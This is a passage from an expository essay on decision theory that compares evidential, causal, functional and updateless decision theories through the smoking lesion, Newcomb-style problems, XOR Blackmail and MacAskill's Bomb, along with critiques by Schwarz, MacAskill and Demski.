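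An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if every agent follows EDT. Suppose a factory makes robots that all run the same program. Half of them like smoking and value it at 10, and the other half mildly dislike it. An inspector will scrap every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each robot values being scrapped at −100. The program uses the robot's preferences to compare acts but can't display them, so the robot can't tell which kind it is. Robots of both kinds also smoke by accident 1% of the time.

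If robots that like smoking always smoke, a robot that smokes has a 99% chance of being one that likes smoking. Smoking is then worth 10 − 99 = −89 to a robot that likes it, and abstaining is worth 0, so EDT recommends abstaining. If robots that like smoking smoke only by accident, smoking is no evidence that a robot likes it. The chance of being scrapped is then 50% either way, and smoking is better by 10. The two acts are equally good when robots that like smoking smoke about 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being scrapped, compared with 50% for one that abstains, and the extra risk exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking.

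These robots nearly always abstain from smoking, which they enjoy, and the inspector scraps them anyway. If they used CDT, they would always smoke and be 10 better off. Nobody here has false statistics or relies on data about agents with a different decision rule, so the example is a counterexample to the claim that a correlation can't exist among agents who all follow EDT.

It does so by using a strange agent that acts on preferences it can't detect. If a robot could see which option its comparison favoured before it acted, it could work out which kind of robot it was, and the tickle defence would apply again. Schwarz's second version of the lesion problem relies on the same kind of ignorance, which he doesn't find strange in people.

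### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Neal keeps the agent's self-knowledge but changes what the lesion does. In the usual story, the lesion affects the desire to smoke. In his other version, everyone has the same desire to smoke, and the lesion affects which decision rule people use.

Neal tells a story about how this could come about. People once believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it, though at the time there was no correlation. They all wanted to smoke, but they wanted to avoid cancer more, and some smoked while others abstained. Later research found that the correlation had become real. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or abstain found no difference in cancer rates, and interviews found no difference between smokers and abstainers in what they believed or wanted. The remaining explanation is that something makes people both more likely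 to get cancer and more likely to use a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Neal admits that this is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the usual story.

The population from the original example works for both versions. In the desire version, the agent notices an urge that is more common among people with the lesion. In the rule version, everyone has the urge, so she learns nothing about whether she has the lesion by noticing it.

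| | Lesion affects desire; she notices the urge | Lesion affects decision rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of cancer before she chooses | 54% | 20.6% |
| Chance of cancer if she smokes | 54% | 43% |
| Chance of cancer if she abstains | 54% | 4.4% |
| EDT value of smoking | −541,000 | −429,000 |
| EDT value of abstaining | −542,000 | −43,800 |
| CDT value of smoking | −541,000 | −205,000 |
| CDT value of abstaining | −542,000 | −206,000 |

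In the desire version, the urge screens off the act from the cancer, and both EDT and CDT recommend smoking. In the rule version, nothing she has observed screens off the act from the cancer. Choosing to smoke raises her estimated chance of cancer from 20.6% to 43%, so EDT recommends abstaining by a wide margin. CDT still recommends smoking by 1,000.

Ahmed and Eells both considered a lesion of this kind and rejected it. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. CDT and EDT agree in that situation, so the lesion can't be working through the choice between them. Neal accepts this for Ahmed's version but avoids the objection by supposing that everybody knows the facts. Eells argued that a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses, because all rational people use the correct one. Neal replies that the debate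 over Newcomb's Problem shows that people can think carefully about decision theory for decades and still be wrong. That seems fair, since at least one side must be mistaken.

The LessWrong argument poses a more serious difficulty. If the agent knew for certain before choosing whether she used a smoker's or an abstainer's rule, her chance of cancer would be 43% with the first and 4.4% with the second, whatever she did. Smoking would be better by 1,000 in both cases, so knowing her rule would have the same effect as noticing an urge. Neal assumes that she gets no such information before her actual decision, and he allows that evidentialists may have an argument that EDT wouldn't recommend abstaining. His version therefore works best for someone who hasn't yet made up her mind about decision theory, which is true of many people but may not be true of a program that can read its own code.

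### Should she smoke in both versions?

Neal also considers functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's successor to TDT, which chooses the best output for the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only a lesion that makes people love smoking, and FDT recommends smoking in that case. Neal infers that it should also recommend smoking in the rule version, because changing the output of the agent's decision function doesn't change the lesion, and if other people use the same function, what they do makes no difference to her. On his reading, only EDT among the three theories gives different advice in the two versions.

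He thinks EDT gets the rule version wrong, and offers a more ordinary comparison. Suppose you notice that people who seem rational get cancer more often than others, perhaps because one gene affects both thinking and health. It would be odd to try to avoid cancer by acting in a way you think is irrational. The comparison is persuasive if you already think smoking is the rational choice, but an evidentialist doesn't think abstaining is irrational, so she can reject that description of it.

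A smoker who gets cancer can still say that the lesion wasn't her fault. Neal concedes that it is less clear whether she can tell an abstainer "you could have done better". Most abstainers don't have the lesion and so tend not to use the rule that would have led them to smoke. They could have done better only with unusual effort.

Neal then supposes that the agent can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the lesion. Once she knows, smoking is no longer evidence about the lesion, so both theories recommend smoking whatever the result. CDT therefore recommends not paying. EDT seems to recommend paying and then smoking, which Neal calls clearly irrational.

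On the earlier figures, if paying is as good a sign as abstaining, paying for the test and then smoking has an expected value of −42,800 minus the fee, compared with −43,800 for just abstaining. The agent would therefore pay up to 1,000 for a result that can't change what she does next.

Ahmed has defended this pattern in the philosopher J. L. Pollock's version of Newcomb's Problem, which includes a $500 test for the gene that the Predictor uses. According to Ahmed, the agent's act is a symptom of what is in the box only until she knows the test result, so she faces different problems before and after the test, and different acts can be rational. His position is consistent, but it means that the test is valuable only because it stops her choice from being bad news. Critics of EDT have objected to this since Lewis called it a policy of managing the news.

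### How close the rule version comes to Newcomb's Problem

Neal says only that the rule version brings us closer to Newcomb's Problem. In both, everyone has the same relevant beliefs and desires, so any difference in their choices must come from how they reason. But the lesion case has no prediction about the particular person choosing.

To bridge this gap, Neal invents an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. The Predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box, then fills the closed box for everyone if the share is above half and for nobody if it is below. You know the share is either 80% or 20%, initially think these equally likely, and consider yourself typical. If you take one box, the chance that you belong to a mostly one-boxing population is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. But everyone in a population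 finds the same thing in the closed box, so those who take both always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and one-boxers can't defend their choice by pointing to greater wealth. Neal thinks CDT is right here, as with the lesion, and applies the same intuition to a Predictor that sorts people into categories.

That step is open to question, because the contents of the closed box, unlike the lesion, depend on what people choose. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* proposes measuring a decision theory's performance in a way that captures the effect of enforcing it uniformly on a population of agents. A rough version of this idea distinguishes Neal's cases. If everyone had to smoke, the average result would be −205,000, and if everyone had to abstain, it would be −206,000, since a fifth of people would have the lesion in either case. If everyone had to take one box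 in the impersonal problem, and the Predictor took this into account, each would get $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 if everyone had to take both. A causal decision theorist will answer that no individual chooses for the whole population, but the comparison shows that the lesion case is not exactly analogous even to the impersonal problem.

To Yudkowsky and Soares, trying to influence what is going on in the background seems to hurt agents in the Smoking Lesion but help them in Newcomb's Problem. They expect the most successful agent to smoke in the first and take one box in the second.

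A LessWrong reader had earlier described a version of the lesion that removes the difference. Before you are born, an evil Omega predicts whether you will smoke, and gives you the lesion if it expects you to. This lesion causes cancer but doesn't affect your desires or your decision rule. As in the original story, whether you have the lesion is settled long before you choose, and smoking does you no harm, so CDT still recommends smoking. The reader thought you should abstain, for the same reason you should take one box. TDT would also recommend abstaining, because the lesion depends on Omega's prediction, which depends on the output of your decision computation. In Neal's rule version, the lesion helps determine which computation you run, but your choice doesn't affect whether you have the lesion.

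## Functional decision theory and its critics

TDT and UDT developed in blog posts and comment threads, and few academic philosophers took up either. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares restated the ideas behind both in an academic paper and called the result functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT treats her decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks which output of that function would give the best outcome.

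To answer, she has to know what else would be different if the output were different. The paper's term for this link is *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. Ordinary causation is a special case, since a scribe who copies a calculator's answers would write something else if the calculator showed something else. Coincidental similarity doesn't count, so if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the one in Tokyo. A Predictor with an accurate model of the agent subjunctively depends on her decision function, but a lesion doesn't.

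### The formula

The paper gives the three theories matching formulas. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph of what depends on what, x for what she has observed, and V for the utility of the outcome. Each theory selects the act *a* with the highest expected V:

```
EDT:  E( V | observation = x, act = a )
CDT:  E( V | observation = x, do(act = a) )
FDT:  E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
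```

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. As in TDT, the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function instead of on her physical act. She also doesn't condition on her observation x, which only determines that she is choosing the output for an agent who has seen x.

FDT and TDT treat observations differently. In Counterfactual Mugging, a TDT agent who hears that the coin landed tails holds that result fixed and refuses to pay. Under the FDT formula, an agent chooses her output for "tails" while still giving heads a probability of one half, so she pays, as she would under UDT.

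Unlike FDT, UDT has no graph, and UDT 1.1 compares policies instead of setting one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses a policy, and that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Dai's problem with two numbered copies is one of these.

### Taking one box and smoking

The paper's main argument compares how much utility agents get on average. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's Problem, with a Predictor that is right 99% of the time, and then the Smoking Lesion:

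| | Newcomb's Problem | Smoking Lesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDT, standard version | One box | Abstain |
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | One box | Smoke |

FDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. In the lesion case, the paper assumes that the agent can't tell whether she likes smoking, so she might be running either of two decision functions, one for people with the lesion and one for people without it. Setting the output of the first function changes what she does only if she has the lesion, and doesn't affect whether she has it. Smoking is therefore better by 1,000 times the probability of the lesion, or 200 if a fifth of people have it.

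Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent who does best takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that neither CDT nor EDT recommends. The table is less damaging to EDT than it looks, because with the tickle defence EDT also recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this, call the lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

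They put more weight on a case called XOR Blackmail, which resembles Drescher's example with the digit of pi. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible Predictor finds out, and sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two statements is true:

- There are no termites, and you will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and you will not pay on receiving the letter.

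Once you receive the letter, EDT recommends paying, because paying is then conclusive evidence that the house has no termites. Perfect self-knowledge doesn't change this. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If one house in ten has them, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for people who would refuse. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

Their argument against CDT uses the Death in Damascus problem. Death, an infallible predictor, will meet you tomorrow wherever you are. You can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and survival would be worth $1,000,000 to you. Under FDT, you accept that you will die either way and save the $1,000. Under CDT, the more confident you are that you will choose one city, the better the other looks. Suppose someone offers you, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, and using it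 to choose would give you an even chance of surviving. A CDT agent declines because she evaluates each city as though Death's location didn't depend on her choice, so she already thinks she has at least an even chance of surviving in one of them.

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He replies that most causal decision theorists don't accept that CDT gets such cases wrong, and that defenders of EDT are equally unpersuaded by the cases against EDT. If so, philosophers don't agree that the two theories have the failures a new theory is supposed to repair.

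### Transparent boxes and blackmail

FDT gives its most unusual advice when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The Predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If you do see both full, FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, while CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

An FDT agent chooses her output for "full" without assuming that she will see a full box. Suppose she would take both boxes if the large one were empty, and the Predictor is right 99% of the time:

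```
take one when full:   0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000  =  990,010
take both when full:  0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000  =   11,000
```

She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, because in both cases getting $1,000,000 depends on a forecast that she will later give up $1,000. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the problems are described. The parallel is awkward for those people, but not for a causal decision theorist, who would keep the $1,000 in both cases.

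In Schwarz's own example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and targets only those people. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

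FDT's advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. In the paper's version, exposure costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. Someone who would pay always gets a letter and loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse gets one only by mistake. If that mistake happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so FDT recommends it even to someone who has already received a letter. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so FDT recommends paying. If ruin costs the same in Schwarz's story, FDT recommends keeping the $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million.

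A reader replied that the situations in which FDT agents do worse can't arise if the predictors are infallible, and are too rare to matter if the predictors are fallible. Schwarz answered that he meant the fallible versions. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thought it fairer to compare how well each theory does in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was better.

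### The father who followed FDT

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that fatherhood would make him miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, it would have given his father the same advice, and the man would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child.

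Suppose, using invented numbers, that a miserable life is worth 10, a happy one 100 and no life 0. FDT then recommends that the man have children if he thinks there is more than a 90% chance that his father would have chosen as he does. A man in the same position who follows CDT stays childless and gets 100.

The same reader objected that the story needs an endless line of fathers, each with the same reason to have a son. Schwarz replied that a merely probable link between father and son is enough, and that he saw no sense, even a statistical one, in which FDT agents do better here. But the son who follows CDT does well because his father followed FDT, just as Dai's CDT program did well because the other programs followed TDT. If the father had followed CDT, the son would probably not have been born. This explains the result but gives the son no reason to have a child, since he can't change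 his own chances of existing.

### Useful dispositions and rational acts

Schwarz thinks the case for FDT confuses useful dispositions with rational acts, which Chappell distinguished with his story about Joe. An engineer who wanted agents to resist blackmail could build them to follow CDT and give them enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. CDT agents who cared about their twins would likewise cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes its advice correct.

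In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) proposes a "global" version of CDT that evaluates acts by what they cause and separately evaluates characters and rules in the same way. Defecting against a twin can then be the right act, even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. MacAskill also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between several measures of success, including an agent's lifetime total, average over repetitions of one problem, and results in merely possible worlds. He adds that the most useful disposition depends on the world, since nobody would want to be an FDT agent in a world that burned such agents at the stake.

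Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. For instance, suppose someone punishes everybody who acts as a copy of an FDT agent would. The penalty is for an act, but only FDT agents are sure to suffer it. Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists will deny that even Newcomb's Problem is fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

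Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, describes FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories and says that its vagueness was partly deliberate. He prefers to defend UDT, where "gets the most utility" has a definite meaning, namely having the highest expected utility under the probabilities held at the start of the problem. MacAskill objects that, by this standard, you should eat an avocado sandwich because you once expected to prefer avocado, even after discovering that you prefer hummus. Demski correctly answers that the policy of eating whichever you turn out to like has the higher expected utility from the start, so the sandwich is not a counterexample.

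Demski also denies that distinguishing acts from dispositions rebuts the main argument for FDT. In his view, the best decision procedure should select the best policy, and the best policy should select the best act. CDT and EDT would both recommend installing FDT for many future problems, whereas FDT would recommend keeping FDT. Someone who thinks it can be wise to become a person who acts unwisely will not accept that procedure, policy and act have to agree.

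### The Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which a useful disposition has a terrible result. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead Predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The Predictor makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying it expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

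CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and the box would contain no bomb. MacAskill says this violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most.

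From the initial point of view, someone who takes Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while someone who takes Right loses $100. Taking Left has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. FDT would therefore recommend Right to anyone who valued her life at more than that.

Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor, then calls the bet irrational because he has seen how the dice landed. He thinks that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that a theory should be judged by its results over that whole process. This defends the policy of taking Left, but the gambler can no longer change his bet once the dice have landed, whereas the agent can still take Right and live.

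Another commenter asked what the simulation had seen. If it saw no bomb, your choice on seeing one doesn't affect the prediction, and UDT also recommends Right. If it saw a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person would still take Right, since only the real person can burn. Dai acknowledged that UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness. The version in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the Predictor predicted what you would do on seeing the bomb.

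A later defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's Problem if the agent and the Predictor both subjunctively depend on the agent's decision procedure. MacAskill can accept that this dependence exists in his own thought experiment and still deny that it matters once the agent has seen the bomb.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by a blogger who favors CDT, describes a variant of Parfit's Hitchhiker. A Predictor wakes you from a deep sleep only if it expects you to cut off your own leg, painfully, thirty years later. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate, and waking is very good for you. FDT recommends cutting off the leg. The delay is longer and the sacrifice much greater than in the original case, so anyone who would pay the driver but keep the leg has to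 say which of those differences matters.

### Supposing false mathematics

FDT inherits TDT's problem of logical counterfactuals. An FDT agent must work out what would follow if its decision function returned a different output, but that function is fixed and can only return what it does return. Both sides have so far assumed that the agent can do this. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operator that supposes a mathematical statement to be true, then admit that they can't define the operator. Their final formula avoids it by requiring the right graph as an input, and they call finding such graphs perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

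Schwarz has three worries about these suppositions. The first is the familiar one that anything follows from a contradiction. The second is that an agent who stays certain of basic arithmetic while denying one of its consequences no longer has coherent probabilities, so a theorem of Joyce's that the paper borrows wouldn't apply to her. The third is that nobody has explained how much else she should hold fixed. If supposing a different output in one problem changes her output in another, FDT might recommend an act in the first problem for the sake of benefits in the second.

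Schwarz suggests that the agent should instead suppose that she is the kind of person who would take both boxes, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which she imagines using a different decision function, but rejected it because the Predictor forecasts the function she actually has. She would still have to imagine the Predictor forecasting that function as though the function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

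Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would follow if her calculation had a different result. Its proponents consider the difficulty of doing this technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may be false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent who has finished her calculation has to suppose the opposite of something she has already worked out.

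Demski answers the worry about coherence with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements without being certain of everything they imply. He concedes that it has so far produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the counterfactuals FDT needs. He would find the lack of an account of these counterfactuals damning if other theories could do without one, but he thinks they can't, because a CDT agent that is itself a program in a universe governed by mathematical laws must also ask what would happen if a fixed computation gave a different result. Schwarz disagrees, because a causal decision theorist who supposes that you take one box can suppose that your decision function recommended it.

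### Deciding which processes run the same function

Even with an account of impossible suppositions, an FDT agent would need to know which things in the world compute her function. MacAskill describes two calculators, one familiar and one foreign, that are identical except that the foreign one shows "−5" where the familiar one shows "5", and "5" where the familiar one shows "−5". They compute different functions if "−" means the same in both countries, but the same function if "−" means "positive" abroad. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't favor either reading, and concludes that there is no fact about whether a Predictor's simulation runs the agent's function.

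An account permissive enough to count both readings has a different problem. If some process in the US economy happened to match the agent's function step by step, she would have to suppose that the economy changed with her choice of boxes.

Demski agrees that this is a serious challenge but thinks the question needs an answer anyway, since whether an organism is suffering seems to depend on which computations it performs. A reader of *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* favored the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation, and said the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. Also, Yudkowsky and Soares only require a Predictor to have an accurate representation of the agent's function, not to run the function itself.

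MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the original argument for taking one box didn't depend on how the Predictor worked. Demski is willing to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He adds that if a Scottish fairy tale inclines a tenth of Scots toward one choice, changing your choice might also change theirs, though perhaps not by enough to alter the forecast.

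In MacAskill's last case, a physical process causes people to take one box and also causes the million to be there. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If a person inspects the process and fills the box accordingly, FDT apparently recommends taking one. MacAskill finds it implausible that making the intermediary gradually more sophisticated would suddenly reverse the advice. Demski replies that every theory has thresholds at which a tiny change makes a different act best. But at an ordinary threshold the two acts are almost equally good, while here the value of taking one box could jump by nearly a million dollars. An FDT agent could avoid the jump by gradually raising the probability it assigns to the box's contents depending on its decision.

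### Attempts to make the theory precise

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. The paper acknowledges that fully specifying FDT requires a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek addresses the need for a theory of logical counterfactuals in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, and treats it as separate from FDT's counterintuitive advice. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on a personal website, sketches an approach that it calls speculative.

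The 2026 essay argues that the most obvious repair fails. Under this repair, an agent asks what she would expect to find if she *learned* that her function returned a certain output. This uses ordinary conditional probabilities but turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. If the lesion makes her more likely to have a function that returns "smoke", she would abstain. Restricting the question to other algorithms doesn't help, because the story could include an algorithm that checks for the lesion and then damages her health. The essay concludes that FDT has no answer even in Newcomb's Problem unless the Predictor runs an exact copy of her.

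Demski answers this kind of charge by pointing to simplified models that work. In modal UDT, the agent derives a set of possible worlds from what it can and can't prove about its own action. In another model, a decision problem is a game tree with one player, and the agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility for the whole tree. The game tree requires no impossible suppositions, but whoever draws it has already decided what depends on the agent's choice.

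The same limit applies to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which tested a different theory in software. Its agent chose a probability of taking one box and played against Predictors of varying accuracy. The agent consistently found the optimal policy, but the experimenters had given it the complete reward structure, including how the rewards depended on its policy.

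*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* addresses the dispute over what it means for one theory to do better than another. It proves that, under certain assumptions, "personal decision theory" is the best theory by its population-wide measure, ahead of both CDT and EDT. An agent who follows this theory chooses the act that would give her the most utility according to her own model. The proof gives one rival to FDT a defined standard of success.

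## Four places to put the decision

Under CDT, TDT, UDT and FDT, an agent compares her options by considering what would happen if something about her were different. CDT varies her physical act, TDT and FDT vary the output of her decision computation, and UDT 1.1 varies her whole policy. A theory's decision point is the thing it varies, the place in the description of a problem where the theory treats the alternatives as still open. The agent holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on the decision point.

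Writers in this debate have used four decision points:

- The act is what the agent physically does, such as picking up one box or two.
- The inner state is the physical machinery that turns what she perceives into what she does, such as a brain or a robot's circuits, as it is at some particular time.
- The output is the result of the computation by which she decides, wherever something carries out that computation.
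- The policy is the rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make.

### Salamon's three kinds of agent

In *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post from September 2009, Anna Salamon compared agents that vary the act, the inner state and the output. She began with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Yesterday someone ate a piece of butter that had never been heated. We want to say that if it had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted, and to deny that it would have stayed solid. In plain logic, both conditionals are true because the butter never reached 150°F.

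Pearl's causal graphs handle such questions once somebody has chosen a model. To find out whether a sunny Wednesday would have brought more people to the beach, you intervene on the weather. But if the question is about your own choice, the graph doesn't tell you which node to set. Salamon described three designs:

| Agent | What it sets | Newcomb's Problem | Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar agent that can't observe it |
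| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions agent | Its physical act | Both boxes | Defect |
| Innards agent | Its circuitry | One box | Defect |
| Algorithm-output agent | The output of its algorithm | One box | Cooperate |

The opponent in her Prisoner's Dilemma is Clippy, a stock LessWrong character who wants only to make paper clips. An innards agent cooperates with Clippy if having cooperative circuitry would physically cause Clippy to cooperate, for instance because Clippy scans the agent's brain. An algorithm-output agent also cooperates if it thinks Clippy is likely enough to be running the same algorithm, even if neither can observe the other.

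Setting a node removes the arrows into it, so each design assumes that some things are independent of others. An actions agent has to treat its act as unrelated to the Predictor's forecast. An innards agent has to treat its circuitry as unrelated to Clippy's, unless one physically affects the other. Salamon showed that Pearl's method is compatible with all three designs, so the method alone can't settle whether to take one box.

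Readers noticed that an agent's act can differ from its algorithm's output. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the agent's hardware, so that its algorithm returns "one box" but its arm takes both. Suppose such an error happens 1% of the time, and the Predictor forecasts the output perfectly but can't foresee the error. Setting the output to "one box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010, and setting it to "both boxes" is worth $990. The error hardly matters here, but one reader wanted the theory to allow for an agent that isn't sure which algorithm its hardware is running.

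### When the inner state is set

An innards agent takes one box only if the inner state it varies comes before the prediction. Suppose the Predictor scans the agent at noon. If the agent varies its circuitry as of 11:00, the scan depends on that circuitry, so the agent takes one box. If it varies its circuitry as of 13:00, the prediction stays fixed, so the agent takes both boxes, as it would if it varied its act.

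A discussion below Salamon's post shows how much depends on the date. One reader imagined a Predictor that looks only at the color of a dot on your forehead. People with a red dot have a brain disorder that makes them answer "one box" to every question, while people with a blue dot have working brains and have all taken both boxes so far. The reader thought every theory would tell someone with a blue dot to take both.

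One reply was that an innards agent might still take one box. More of the world can depend on the agent's inner state if the agent places that state further back in time. If it varies the circuitry it had before the Predictor noticed the pattern, and that circuitry influenced the people the Predictor learned from, then different circuitry might have led to a different rule about dots.

Asking whether Rachel should envy Irene's choice is much the same as asking whether someone standing in front of the boxes may treat the state her brain was in at 11:00 as still up to her.

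### Which program is the agent?

Placing the decision at the output requires the agent to know which computation is hers. The month after Salamon's post, Robin Hanson argued in *What Program Are You?* (2009) that no physical object corresponds to a unique program. You can describe any object as a program running on some data and draw the line between the two wherever you like. At one extreme, all objects run the same program, the laws of physics, on different data, and at the other, each distinct physical state is its own program with no data.

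These descriptions lead to different advice. If your program is the laws of physics, "choose as though controlling the output of your computation" means choosing as though you controlled every object in the universe. If your program is your exact physical state, it means choosing as though you controlled only yourself.

Yudkowsky replied that TDT's "this computation" means the specific equation that finds the act with the highest expected utility, not the agent's whole brain. He compared it to a calculator that shows 6 when you type 3 + 3. You can take this as a fact about 3 + 3, about calculators with this wiring, or about whether 3 + 3 is even. If your reasoning is sound, these readings will give consistent predictions about what another calculator shows. He asked for a case in which it matters which computation an agent thinks it is.

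One reader proposed a Prisoner's Dilemma between two similar but not identical programs. Yudkowsky answered that an outside observer who learned one program's output would have just as much trouble working out the other's. That is true, but solving the problem would then require a theory of mathematical reasoning that nobody had. He also conceded that he didn't know what an agent should do if it can only approximate the equation.

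Another reader suggested giving the agent the division into program and data, just as EDT takes probabilities as given and CDT takes causal relations as given. This reader thought the right division was obvious in most problems. Hanson said it rarely seemed obvious to him, and asked which part of him was program and which was data. Another proposal was to count as program whatever the agent fully controls and can hold constant across all the situations in the problem. This fits Dai's problem with two numbered copies, where the shared code is the program and the number is data. But the definition is circular, because the theory was supposed to use the program to work out what the agent controls.

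### Six theories from two questions

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the act and the policy in the same graph. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra node for its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's act is her decision rule, and when she has only one decision to make, this is the same as her policy. In Newcomb's Problem, the rule influences the payoff in two ways:

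```
decision rule  --->  act  --->  payoff
decision rule  --->  prediction mechanism  --->  prediction  --->  payoff
```

MacDermott and colleagues then classify theories by two questions. One is whether the agent treats an alternative as evidence, considers its physical effects, or considers its logical effects. The other is whether she updates. An updating agent compares acts given what she has observed, and an updateless agent compares decision rules without taking her observation into account. The answers combine into six formulas for expected utility:

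```
              updating                       updateless
evidential    E( U | act, observation )      E( U | rule )
causal        E( U | do(act), observation )  E( U | do(rule) )   physical effects
functional    E( U | do(act), observation )  E( U | do(rule) )   logical effects
```

EDT and CDT are the updating theories in the first two rows, and FDT is the updateless theory in the third. The paper works out what all six recommend in Newcomb's Problem, in its transparent version and in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code:

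| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updating FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's Problem because the decision rule comes before the prediction. It needs no logical effects to do this, even when the boxes are transparent. It defects against a twin because the same source code compiles separately into each agent's rule, so physically changing one rule doesn't change the other. An FDT agent instead supposes that the source code compiles differently everywhere, which changes both rules. Updateless CDT resembles Salamon's innards agent in these respects.

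To one-box when the boxes are transparent, the agent has to place the decision at the rule and also stop conditioning on what she sees. If she compares rules but still takes it as given that she has seen the million, the million is there under every rule she considers, so she prefers a rule that takes both boxes.

TDT doesn't fit neatly into either column, since it pays in Parfit's Hitchhiker but not in Counterfactual Mugging. The grid doesn't include an agent that disregards only the observations that depend on her output.

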